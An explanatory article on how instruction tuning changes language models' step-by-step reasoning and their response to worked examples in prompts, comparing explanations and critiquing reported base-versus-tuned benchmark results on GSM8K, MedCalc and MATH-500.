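# How instruction tuning changes the way language models are brought to reason, and their sensitivity to worked examples in the prompt

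## Base models, instruction tuning and worked examples in prompts

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model built to continue text into one that responds to requests. Nearly every chatbot in public use runs on a model tuned this way. Many language models can work through an arithmetic or logic problem step by step before tuning, and researchers disagree about whether tuning improves this ability, damages it, or mostly changes which prompts bring it out. Much of the disagreement concerns worked examples, which are solved problems that the user puts in the prompt before the new one. In some experiments, tuned models reasoned well only when the prompt included such examples, while in others the examples made no difference.

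### The base model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise this product for an enormous body of web pages, books and code. The result is a *base model*, a model trained only to predict text.

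Pretraining does not require that an answer follow a question, since on the web a question may just as well be followed by another question or an advertisement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models gave the right name, so in this case tuning changed the form of the response but not the answer.

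The distinction between base and tuned models has since become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose base versions first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. The developers then trained them on another 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces", written records of step-by-step reasoning. The base models have therefore been trained to predict instructions and long solutions, though they have not yet been tuned to be assistants. If a recent base model reasons well without help, that ability may come from such data rather than from ordinary web text.

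### Instruction tuning and its stages

An early definition comes from Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, who rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on types of task outside the training set. The recipe that later developers took as standard is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It has three steps:

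1. Contractors write good responses to prompts (the training set had about 13,000 prompts), and the model trains to predict those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction; only the data differ.
2. The contractors rank alternative responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer.
3. The first model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

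Many developers now replace the last two steps with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Below, *instruction tuning* means training on instructions with good responses and any preference training after it, and a *tuned model* is one trained this way.

The contents of the tuning data matter to how a model responds to worked examples. Some of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors wrote for the first InstructGPT models consisted of an instruction and several query-and-response pairs, so the models were trained on prompts that already contained examples. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published all the data for Tülu 3, including some 220,000 synthetic mathematics problems, each with a multi-step solution. A tuned model may therefore have been trained a great deal on reasoning in one layout and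 very little on reasoning in another. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, because the developers do not release the data.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer kind of training named by Lambert and colleagues, needs neither demonstrations nor human preferences. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. Supervised tuning maximizes the probability of a response that someone else wrote, whereas this method maximizes the expected reward r(x, y) over responses y that the model itself generates for a problem x, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

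This kind of training can therefore only reinforce attempts the model already makes. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, Verma (2026) reports a first run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Every attempt failed, so the update had nothing to reinforce.

Much of the evidence on what training does to reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a newer method. For instance, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with counterparts that had reinforcement learning and no supervised stage. This comparison applies to instruction tuning only by analogy, because reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own responses, while instruction tuning trains it on responses from other sources.

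Many released assistants have had both supervised tuning and further training, so comparing only the base model with the final one does not show which stage produced a difference. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, for example, scored 76.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, after supervised tuning, 84.3% after preference training and 87.6% after reinforcement learning.

### One problem, three prompts

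A GSM8K-style problem might ask how many rolls a baker has after starting with 4 trays of 6, selling 15 and baking 8 more. The answer is 17. A researcher can present this problem to a model in at least three ways.

| Prompt | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Question alone | A baker has 4 trays of 6 rolls. She sells 15 rolls and bakes 8 more. How many rolls does she have? |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | The same question, then: "Let's think step by step." |
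| Few-shot chain of thought | First a solved problem: "A library has 2 shelves of 9 books and lends out 5. How many are left? Two shelves of 9 make 18 books. 18 − 5 = 13. The answer is 13." Usually several more like it. Then the baker question. |

A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The solved library problem is an *exemplar*. A *zero-shot* prompt contains no exemplars, and a *few-shot* prompt contains a handful. *In-context learning* is a model's use of exemplars in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, made it widely known. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

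Those exemplars contained answers but no steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the steps in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With eight such exemplars, PaLM 540B, a Google base model, reached 56.9% on GSM8K, compared with 17.9% with answer-only exemplars. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the exemplars with the "step by step" sentence in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. This raised the GSM8K score of a tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from 10.4% to 40.7%, and that of PaLM 540B from 12.5% to 43.0%.

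These results gave the field its notion of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by a prompt, a way of generating text, or a little training. PaLM's weights were the same under every prompt, although the eight worked solutions could have taught it something about word problems. "Let's think step by step" is much stronger evidence of an existing ability because it contains no arithmetic.

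Exemplars show a model all at once that steps are wanted, what the steps look like and how to finish, which makes gains from them hard to interpret. Without exemplars, Kojima and colleagues had to prompt the model twice, once for the reasoning and again with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that a program could score. In few-shot prompts, a closing sentence such as "The answer is 13" in the exemplars shows the model how to give its answer in that form, so the second prompt isn't needed.

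### Chat templates

Developers tune assistants on conversations in a fixed layout called the *chat template*. Special markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the response should start. An earlier convention put ordinary words for "human" and "assistant" before each message. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba abandoned this convention in its Qwen models because those words also occur in normal text, unlike the special markers, which never appear in pretraining.

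With a chat template, researchers can put all the exemplars in one user message or present each as an earlier exchange in the conversation. Base models can have templates too. *DUET* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, ran every prompt for the Qwen3 base models through the template that ships with them. So the text that reaches a base model and a tuned model may differ even when studies describe the prompt as the same.

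### Decoding and pass@k

The model outputs probabilities, and a *decoding* method turns them into text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always gives the same response. Both 2022 chain-of-thought studies used it. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. A temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If one token is twice as likely as another at T = 1, it is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about a million times as likely at T = 0.05, so sampling at T = 0.05 is close to greedy decoding.

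It is also possible to supply the first words of the response and let the model continue. This is *prefilling*. Wang and colleagues use it to separate two quantities. For a prompt x, the probability of a response with opening c and continuation y is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

A model could fail at word problems because it seldom starts to reason, or because it reasons badly once it starts. Prefilling fixes the opening of the response, so it tests only how well the model reasons from there.

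*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in twenty on every problem has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@20 of 64%. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for large k comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Verma saw pass@1 rise by about two points and pass@64 fall by about three after reinforcement learning.

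Pass@k also depends on temperature. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, drew twenty answers per problem from their tuned models at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting, samples diverge only where two tokens are almost equally likely, so the twenty answers may amount to far fewer than twenty independent tries.

Most of the measurements use a few benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, each needing a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 has 500 harder, competition-style problems. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks in logic, language and keeping track of things, chosen because earlier models did badly on them. Strong models now have little room to improve on these tests. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 88.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 96.2% on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, so worked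 examples could raise its MATH score by at most 3.8 points. The benchmarks are more useful for measuring the effect of prompts on smaller or older models, which have more room to improve.

### Three meanings of "sensitive to exemplars"

Researchers use this phrase for at least three different things, and Kojima and colleagues' experiments on text-davinci-002 happen to contain an instance of each.

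*Exemplar gain* is accuracy with exemplars minus accuracy without them, so interpreting it requires knowing which prompt was used without exemplars. On GSM8K, the model scored 48.7% with eight chain-of-thought exemplars, 40.7% with only the "step by step" sentence added to the question, and 10.4% with the question alone. The exemplar gain is 8 points over the "step by step" prompt and about 38 points over the question alone.

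*Prompt variance* is how much the output or accuracy changes across prompts that ask for the same thing. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encourage reasoning on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Accuracy ranged from 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" to 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof". None of these prompts contained exemplars, but reordering or rewording exemplars can also cause prompt variance.

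*Exemplar influence* is how much the content of the exemplars changes the answer. The model scored 88.2% on MultiArith with arithmetic exemplars but only 27.0% with exemplars from a multiple-choice test of common sense, far worse than with the "step by step" sentence and no exemplars. The common-sense exemplars did less harm on AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice algebra test, where the model scored 31.9% with them and 39.0% with algebra exemplars. Much of the influence therefore seems to have come from the format of the answer.

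A model can be high on one of these and low on another. Here are two invented models and their accuracy on the same test:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request, no exemplars | 50% | 80% |
| Eight correct exemplars | 80% | 80% |
| Eight exemplars with wrong steps and answers | 79% | 45% |
| Ten rewordings of the request, no exemplars | 48–52% | 62–88% |

Exemplars raise Model A's accuracy by 30 points, but their content barely matters. Perhaps they serve only as a cue to write out steps. Good exemplars don't improve Model B's accuracy, so a study that measured only gain would find it insensitive to them. But bad exemplars lower its accuracy by 35 points, and its accuracy also varies widely with the wording of the request. Careful researchers could therefore disagree about which model is more sensitive to exemplars.

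The literature uses "sensitivity to exemplars" in more than one sense. When Wei and colleagues called it a key consideration in 2022, their example was of prompt variance, with GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test ranging from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the exemplars. In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues used almost the same words about something else. Most of their tuned models scored lower than the corresponding base models on GSM8K without exemplars but roughly caught up when given eight. They suggested that tuning may change how reasoning is elicited and make models more sensitive to CoT exemplars. Their evidence concerns exemplar gain, the improvement from adding exemplars, and doesn't show whether tuned models follow the content of exemplars more or less closely. Is their suggestion right, and if so, what about the tuning causes the change?

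## Explanations of the change and what each predicts

Munjal and colleagues don't say what in the tuning produced their results. They compared finished models without separately varying the tuning data, the training objective or the prompt format, and they state that they make no causal claim. Other researchers have proposed, or come close to proposing, five kinds of explanation. Tuning may change how often a model starts to reason, how much it relies on its existing associations, which prompt layouts suit it, or how well it reasons. Alternatively, exemplars may mostly help the scoring program find the answer. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

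### The likelihood explanation

The likelihood explanation is that tuning changes how likely a model is to begin reasoning but leaves the reasoning itself largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, distinguishing what a model can do from what it is likely to do. When they gave base models and their reinforcement-learned counterparts the same text, the models' next-token predictions differed most at the first two tokens of the response and very little after that.

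The idea can be turned into a formula for accuracy. As with prefilling, split a response to a problem x into an opening c and a continuation y, with probability p(c | x) · p(y | x, c). Accuracy on x is the total probability of all the correct responses. If a(c) is the chance that a response with opening c ends in the right answer, then

accuracy = Σ p(c | x) · a(c), summed over all openings c

Now sort the openings into those that start a chain of thought and those that don't. Let r be the total probability of the openings that start one, a₁ the average accuracy after them, and a₀ the average accuracy after the rest, with each opening weighted by its probability. The sum becomes

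accuracy = r · a₁ + (1 − r) · a₀

The three invented models below are equally good at reasoning (a₁ = 0.9 and a₀ = 0.3) and differ only in r.

| Invented model | r without exemplars | Accuracy | r with exemplars | Accuracy | Exemplar gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Tuned, often answers at once | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Tuned, nearly always reasons | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 |

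If exemplars don't change a₁ or a₀, the exemplar gain is the change in r multiplied by a₁ − a₀, which is 0.6 here. For the last model, exemplars could raise r by at most 0.01, for a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The same mechanism can therefore explain why tuned models depend on exemplars in one study while exemplars have little or no effect in another. Tuning on short, direct answers would tend to lower r, and tuning on long worked solutions to raise it.

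*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the second kind of study. It reports no gain from exemplars in strong recent tuned models, and suggests that these models saw so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need to be shown it. On this account, r in the formula is near 1. But the paper's prompts also told the models to reason step by step, which would raise r regardless of training.

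The formula is harder to apply to Munjal and colleagues' results. Their prompt for tuned models also asked for step-by-step thinking, in a separate field before the answer. If the models complied, r was already high without exemplars, so a low r can't explain the low scores. Checking whether they complied would require reading the responses.

Prefilling is a more direct test, because supplying an opening that starts the reasoning sets r to about 1 in both models. If the tuned model still trails the base model by as much as before, the likelihood explanation is wrong for that pair. Wang and colleagues supplied such openings to base models, but their evidence concerns reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning, and none of the openings they tried worked well for Llama-3.1-8B.

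### In-context learning as inference about the task

The formula doesn't explain why exemplars would raise r. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers one answer, treating in-context learning as inferring which task the prompt is an instance of. One of its prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". The model was trained on many short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation. The first two lines make it probable that the task is to give nationalities, so "Polish" becomes a more likely continuation than "physicist".

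Formally, the prediction is a mixture over tasks t:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | t, prompt) · p(t | prompt), summed over tasks t

By Bayes' rule, p(t | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | t) · p(t). The *prior*, p(t), is the probability of task t before any evidence from the prompt.

Prompts with exemplars differ from ordinary text, since real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the task in a simplified setting where each task is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. With enough exemplars, the model's top prediction becomes correct, provided that each exemplar distinguishes the true task from other tasks by more than the noise that the unnatural jumps introduce. Longer exemplars help more to distinguish the tasks, which may be one reason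 that written-out steps help.

They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens from five such processes. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars, but not when the exemplars came from a process absent from the training data. In one variant, accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, but recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout initially interferes with the model's predictions. A negative exemplar gain is therefore compatible with the theory.

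If tuning shifts the prior over tasks, it changes how much the exemplars have to correct. Suppose there are two tasks, "write a worked solution" and "give only the answer", and each exemplar with steps is five times as probable under the first. Each exemplar then multiplies the odds of the first task by five. A base model that starts at a probability of 0.9 reaches 0.98 after one exemplar. A tuned model that starts at 0.4 gains more, reaching 0.77 after one and 0.94 after two, while a tuned model that starts at 0.99 gains almost nothing. This is the same as the likelihood explanation, with r as the probability of the worked-solution task.

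In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning works this way by fitting a formula with separate terms for the prior and for the model's knowledge of each task. In small models trained on the kind of data Xie and colleagues used, light supervised tuning on one task changed the prior a lot but the task knowledge only a little. Preference training did more damage, and even reduced the probability the models gave to correct continuations of the favoured task. Fits to Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning also suggested that tuning changed the prior rather than the task knowledge.

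### The prior explanation

Another explanation is that tuning shifts the model's prior, so the model relies more on what it already associates with a task and less on the exemplars.

The main evidence comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023), which gave models exemplars with reversed labels, such as favourable reviews marked "negative". It scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the exemplars would score below 50%. With every label reversed, accuracy fell as low as 31% for the PaLM base models, but Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did not fall below chance at any size. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", however, the tuned models did better than the base models, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Tuning therefore seems to have improved learning from exemplars where the model had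 no contrary association, while making existing associations harder to override.

Model size also matters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn reversed meanings for familiar labels from prompt examples alone.

A stronger prior probably doesn't fully explain the change. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 16 exemplars per class, or 32 for a two-way task. If each reversed label multiplied the odds of the reversed task by five, 32 of them would outweigh prior odds of 10²² to 1 against it. It is more plausible that the tuned models also gave each exemplar little weight.

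These were classification tasks with no written steps, so applying the result to reasoning is an extrapolation. If it carries over, errors in the exemplars' steps should mislead a tuned model less than its base model. It would count against the prior explanation if tuned models copied such errors more often than base models, or if tuning on unrelated or arbitrary labels made no difference to how closely a model follows exemplars. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that such tuning does make a difference.

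### The format-match explanation

A tuned model may do best on prompts laid out like those it was tuned on, whether or not those included exemplars. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) saw something like this in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, where they further trained FlanT5, a family of small instruction-tuned models, on solutions to GSM8K problems. When the training prompts had no exemplars, the model became more accurate without exemplars but gradually lost its ability to use them. Fu and colleagues think the same trade-off explains why OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than code-davinci-002 without exemplars and worse with them.

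The match isn't symmetrical, though, because training on prompts with exemplars also improved accuracy on prompts without them. A strict version of the explanation would not predict this.

Whether format match can explain Munjal and colleagues' results depends on tuning data that outsiders often can't see. A chat model trained mostly on single requests should do well on a bare question and gain little from eight exemplars. Most of the models they tested did the reverse. Format match could explain this only if those models trained on many prompts with exemplars, or if the prompt without exemplars was unfamiliar in some other way, perhaps because of the required output format. A cleaner test is to tune two copies of a model on the same problems and solutions, one with exemplars in the prompts and the other without. If both copies then gain equally from exemplars, format match isn't the cause.

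### The scoring explanation

Suppose the scoring program recognizes only a share s of the correct answers. Then

measured accuracy = s · true accuracy

A model that is right 87% of the time appears to score 54% if s is 0.62. According to the scoring explanation, exemplars that end in the expected format can raise s to 1, and the measured accuracy to 87%, without any change in the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues suggested an early form of this explanation in 2022, when they took their results with mismatched exemplars as evidence that models use exemplars mostly to infer the format.

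Cheng and colleagues argue that scoring errors explain the apparent benefit of exemplars in recent tuned models. The common scoring programs they examined take the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer, and miscount some answers that the model has put in a LaTeX box, as instructed in the prompt. After they corrected the program, the advantage of exemplars disappeared in the stronger models. In weaker or older ones, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, exemplars still raised accuracy considerably, so scoring errors can't fully explain the gain in those models.

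Scoring is a particular concern when a study treats base and tuned models differently. Munjal and colleagues used a small language model to extract the base models' answers from free text, but they required the tuned models to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and used a program to repair malformed JSON. The value of s could easily have differed between the two groups.

### The capability explanation

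Tuning may instead add to or damage the ability to reason. Fu and colleagues' results could be read as showing both. Their further training raised the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.1% to 27.1%, but its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 41.8% to zero with chain-of-thought prompts and from 47.4% to 19.6% with answer-only prompts. They describe this as trading general ability for mathematical ability, which they attribute to a small model's limited capacity.

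The loss may be partly an artefact. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing should score above zero, and a model that scores exactly zero has probably stopped producing answers in a usable form. The gain is also ambiguous. Further training took the 3-billion-parameter T5, a base model, from 0.7% to 20.6% on GSM8K, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the base model could already solve some of those problems on a lucky attempt. Fu and colleagues say that instruction tuning elicits abilities that a base model has not fully released, which is closer to the likelihood explanation.

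Exemplars can also help a model that lacks the ability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that exemplars give weaker models intermediate steps those models struggle to produce alone. The capability explanation would be much less convincing if changing the prompt or decoding, without changing the weights, removed the difference between base and tuned models.

### What the formulas assume

The formula with r, a₁ and a₀ assumes the split it is meant to explain. It fits any model once someone has decided which openings count as reasoning, so a good fit is no evidence for the likelihood explanation. The invented tuned model's score of 0.54 could come from r = 0.4 and a₁ = 0.9, or from r = 0.9 and a₁ = 0.57, which would be a real loss of ability. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring r separately. Exemplars may also change a₁ by showing a better method. The formula holds for one problem at a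 time, so if a model skips the steps mainly on easy problems, averages over a whole benchmark will exaggerate how much accuracy the model loses by skipping them.

Task inference has a similar weakness, because the researcher chooses the list of tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that the standard theories cover only tasks represented in the pretraining data. A model also need not represent a prior anywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as producing a rule that approximates Bayesian prediction without explicitly calculating it when the model is in use.

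Researchers disagree about how closely in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make later. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this rule and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models sequences of biased coin flips and found that the models' updates broadly followed Bayes' rule, with most of the error coming from poor priors. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula predicted the later part of the curve best in their small models, but on seven released tuned models, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well. The prior is therefore a useful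 summary of behaviour, but no one has yet shown that it exists inside the model.

The explanations do differ in what they predict when a researcher changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Exemplar gain | Altered exemplars | Changed decoding | Changed tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Large if the tuned model seldom starts to reason, near zero if it nearly always does | Wrong steps do little harm if they still prompt reasoning | Prefilling the start of a solution removes most of the gain | More worked solutions shrink the gain |
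| Prior | Small where the model's existing habits suit the task | Wrong labels or steps sway the tuned model less than the base model | Little effect on how closely the model follows exemplars | Arbitrary labels increase exemplar influence |
| Format-match | Large after tuning with exemplars, small or negative after tuning without | Layout matters more than content | Little effect while the prompt layout stays the same | Adding exemplars to the tuning prompts raises the gain |
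| Scoring | Disappears with a scorer that reads every format | Only changes to the final answer's format matter | Prefilling the answer phrase after the reasoning recovers the gain | Tuning on the expected answer format removes the gain |
| Capability | Large where exemplars supply steps the model can't produce | Wrong steps do harm where the model depends on them | Neither prefilling nor repeated sampling closes the gap between base and tuned models | Teaching new skills matters more than changing the layout |

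## Base and tuned models compared with and without exemplars

Comparing how much exemplars help a base model and its tuned version requires four scores, since each model's accuracy is needed with and without exemplars. Munjal and colleagues collected these scores for eight pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM, DeepSeek and Kimi families. The pairs range in size from Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, to Kimi-K2, with a trillion.

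The comparison uses GSM8K, MATH-500 and two less familiar benchmarks. MedCalc has about 1,000 calculations that a doctor might make from a patient's notes, such as a dose or a risk score. Math-Perturb Hard has 279 competition problems, altered so that the original solution method fails. Every score is pass@20, which means a model gets credit for a problem if any of its 20 answers is right.

The main aim was to see whether base models with a better sampling method could match tuned ones, not to measure sensitivity to exemplars.

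### Grade-school problems

| Model | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, 8-shot | Exemplar gain | Base, zero-shot | Base, 8-shot | Exemplar gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 85.82 | 0.98 | 86.50 | 83.25 | −3.25 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.02 | 90.07 | 18.05 | 86.50 | 93.25 | 6.75 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.86 | 81.27 | 19.41 | 56.71 | 73.92 | 17.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93 | 96.06 | 28.13 | 97.65 | 92.95 | −4.70 |
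| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.42 | 30.40 | 97.72 | 96.21 | −1.51 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 91.51 | 33.36 | 90.82 | 95.37 | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.90 | 95.83 | 25.93 | 96.59 | 97.12 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 95.83 | 28.20 | 98.86 | 97.88 | −0.98 |

The tuned model gained more from exemplars in all eight pairs. The average gain was 23.1 points for the tuned models and 2.3 for the base models, four of which did slightly worse with exemplars. Without exemplars, the base model scored higher in every pair except Llama3-3B, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With eight exemplars, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four, and no gap was larger than 7.4 points.

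Munjal and colleagues conclude that the base models' reasoning is already active without exemplars, while the tuned models need exemplars to bring it out. That is a fair reading of the scores if they can be taken at face value.

### Medical calculations

On MedCalc the pattern breaks down. Here the few-shot prompt had one exemplar instead of eight.

| Model | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, one-shot | Exemplar gain | Base, zero-shot | Base, one-shot | Exemplar gain |
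|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.37 | 57.02 | 26.65 | 42.69 | 52.05 | 9.36 |
| SmolLM-3B | 39.26 | 43.74 | 4.48 | 61.89 | 44.79 | −17.10 |
| Llama3-3B | 28.94 | 34.57 | 5.63 | 62.08 | 46.42 | −15.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.83 | 67.81 | 10.98 | 52.05 | 72.40 | 20.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.17 | 76.22 | 16.05 | 70.11 | 79.08 | 8.97 |
| Llama3-70B | 44.89 | 42.50 | −2.39 | 51.67 | 61.60 | 9.93 |
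| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.81 | 74.79 | 8.98 | 62.99 | 78.99 | 16.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.11 | 74.79 | 4.68 | 76.22 | 89.40 | 13.18 |

The tuned model gained more from the exemplar in four pairs and the base model in the other four, which include the three largest. Base models led in six pairs without the exemplar and in seven with it, and for Llama3-70B the gap grew from 6.78 points to 19.10. One exemplar was enough to help most of the base models but may be too few to help a tuned model much.

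Some of these numbers also look like copying errors. The zero-shot scores of the SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models are identical in six of MedCalc's seven question categories and differ by 0.83 points in the seventh. Two models from different developers would hardly ever agree that closely. The one-shot scores of the Qwen3-0.6B base model are the same in every category as the zero-shot scores of the Qwen3-8B base model. These rows affect four pairs, including three of the four in which the tuned model gains more. The base model gains more in three of the four remaining pairs.

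Pass@20 is also a generous measure on this benchmark. Many clinical scales for risk, severity or diagnosis produce small whole numbers, and 20 random guesses among ten possible values would include the right one 88% of the time. In the zero-shot condition, the Qwen3-0.6B base model scored 93.33% on the diagnosis questions, compared with 68.33% for the tuned Kimi-K2. The Qwen model scored only 5% on questions about dates and 10% on dosages. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to make diagnostic calculations but not count days, so lucky guesses seem a better explanation. Base models led in all eight pairs on risk and on diagnosis, but tuned models led in three pairs on laboratory values, where a lucky guess is less likely.

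One MedCalc result does support the likelihood explanation. Munjal and colleagues also asked the MedCalc questions without requesting any steps. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" raised the tuned Kimi-K2 from 38.01% to 70.11%, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 40.88% to 65.81%, and Llama3-70B from 21.78% to 44.89%. For these three models, adding the sentence raised scores far more than adding an exemplar afterwards did. The tuned Qwen3 models gained 0 to 4.4 points from the sentence, as one would expect if they were already writing out steps.

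The paper contrasts these jumps with the base models' strong scores under the direct prompt. But each of the eight base models has identical scores under the direct and step-by-step prompts in every category. The same runs were probably used for both prompts, in which case nobody measured how much the step-by-step sentence helps a base model.

### Competition problems

The results on MATH-500 are different again, and they depend on whether the paper used a standard grader or Math-Verify. The paper doesn't state whether these prompts contained exemplars.

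| Model | Base, standard grader | Tuned, standard grader | Tuned minus base | Tuned minus base, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
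| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Tuning appears to lower the scores of the two mid-sized Qwen3 models sharply under the standard grader but barely at all under Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found errors in both graders. Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because of its LaTeX command, and both graders rejected the letter C because the reference answer had it in brackets.

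The gains for the small models are too large for the choice of grader to explain. Llama3-3B improves by at least 30 points under either grader. This is better evidence for the capability explanation than the GSM8K results, because the base model still did poorly with a generous decoding method. Part of the gain could still come from format, since a base model that solves a problem but never states its answer clearly gets no credit.

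On Math-Perturb Hard, the tuned Llama3-70B fell to 22.22% and the tuned Kimi-K2 to 76.34%. The paper presents such drops as a sign that tuned models are sensitive to prompt structure, but it reports no base-model scores on this benchmark, so the altered problems may just be harder for every model. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. For the tuned Qwen3-14B, it is 38 points with the standard grader and 16 with Math-Verify.

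### Twenty tries against almost one

The pass@20 scores of the base and tuned models are not directly comparable because the 20 responses were generated differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one response from each of the 20 most likely first tokens, so every response opens differently. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, so those 20 responses may be nearly the same.

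Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on one try. With 20 independent tries, its pass@20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. If all 20 tries are copies of one response, its pass@20 is 20%.

The difference distorts exemplar gains as well as overall scores. For example, if exemplars raise the chance of success per try from 20% to 50% for both a base model and its tuned version, the base model's score over 20 independent tries rises from 98.8% to almost exactly 100%, a gain of about one point. The tuned model, which effectively has a single try, goes from 20% to 50%. Someone looking only at the scores would think that exemplars help the tuned model much more, although their effect per try is the same for both models.

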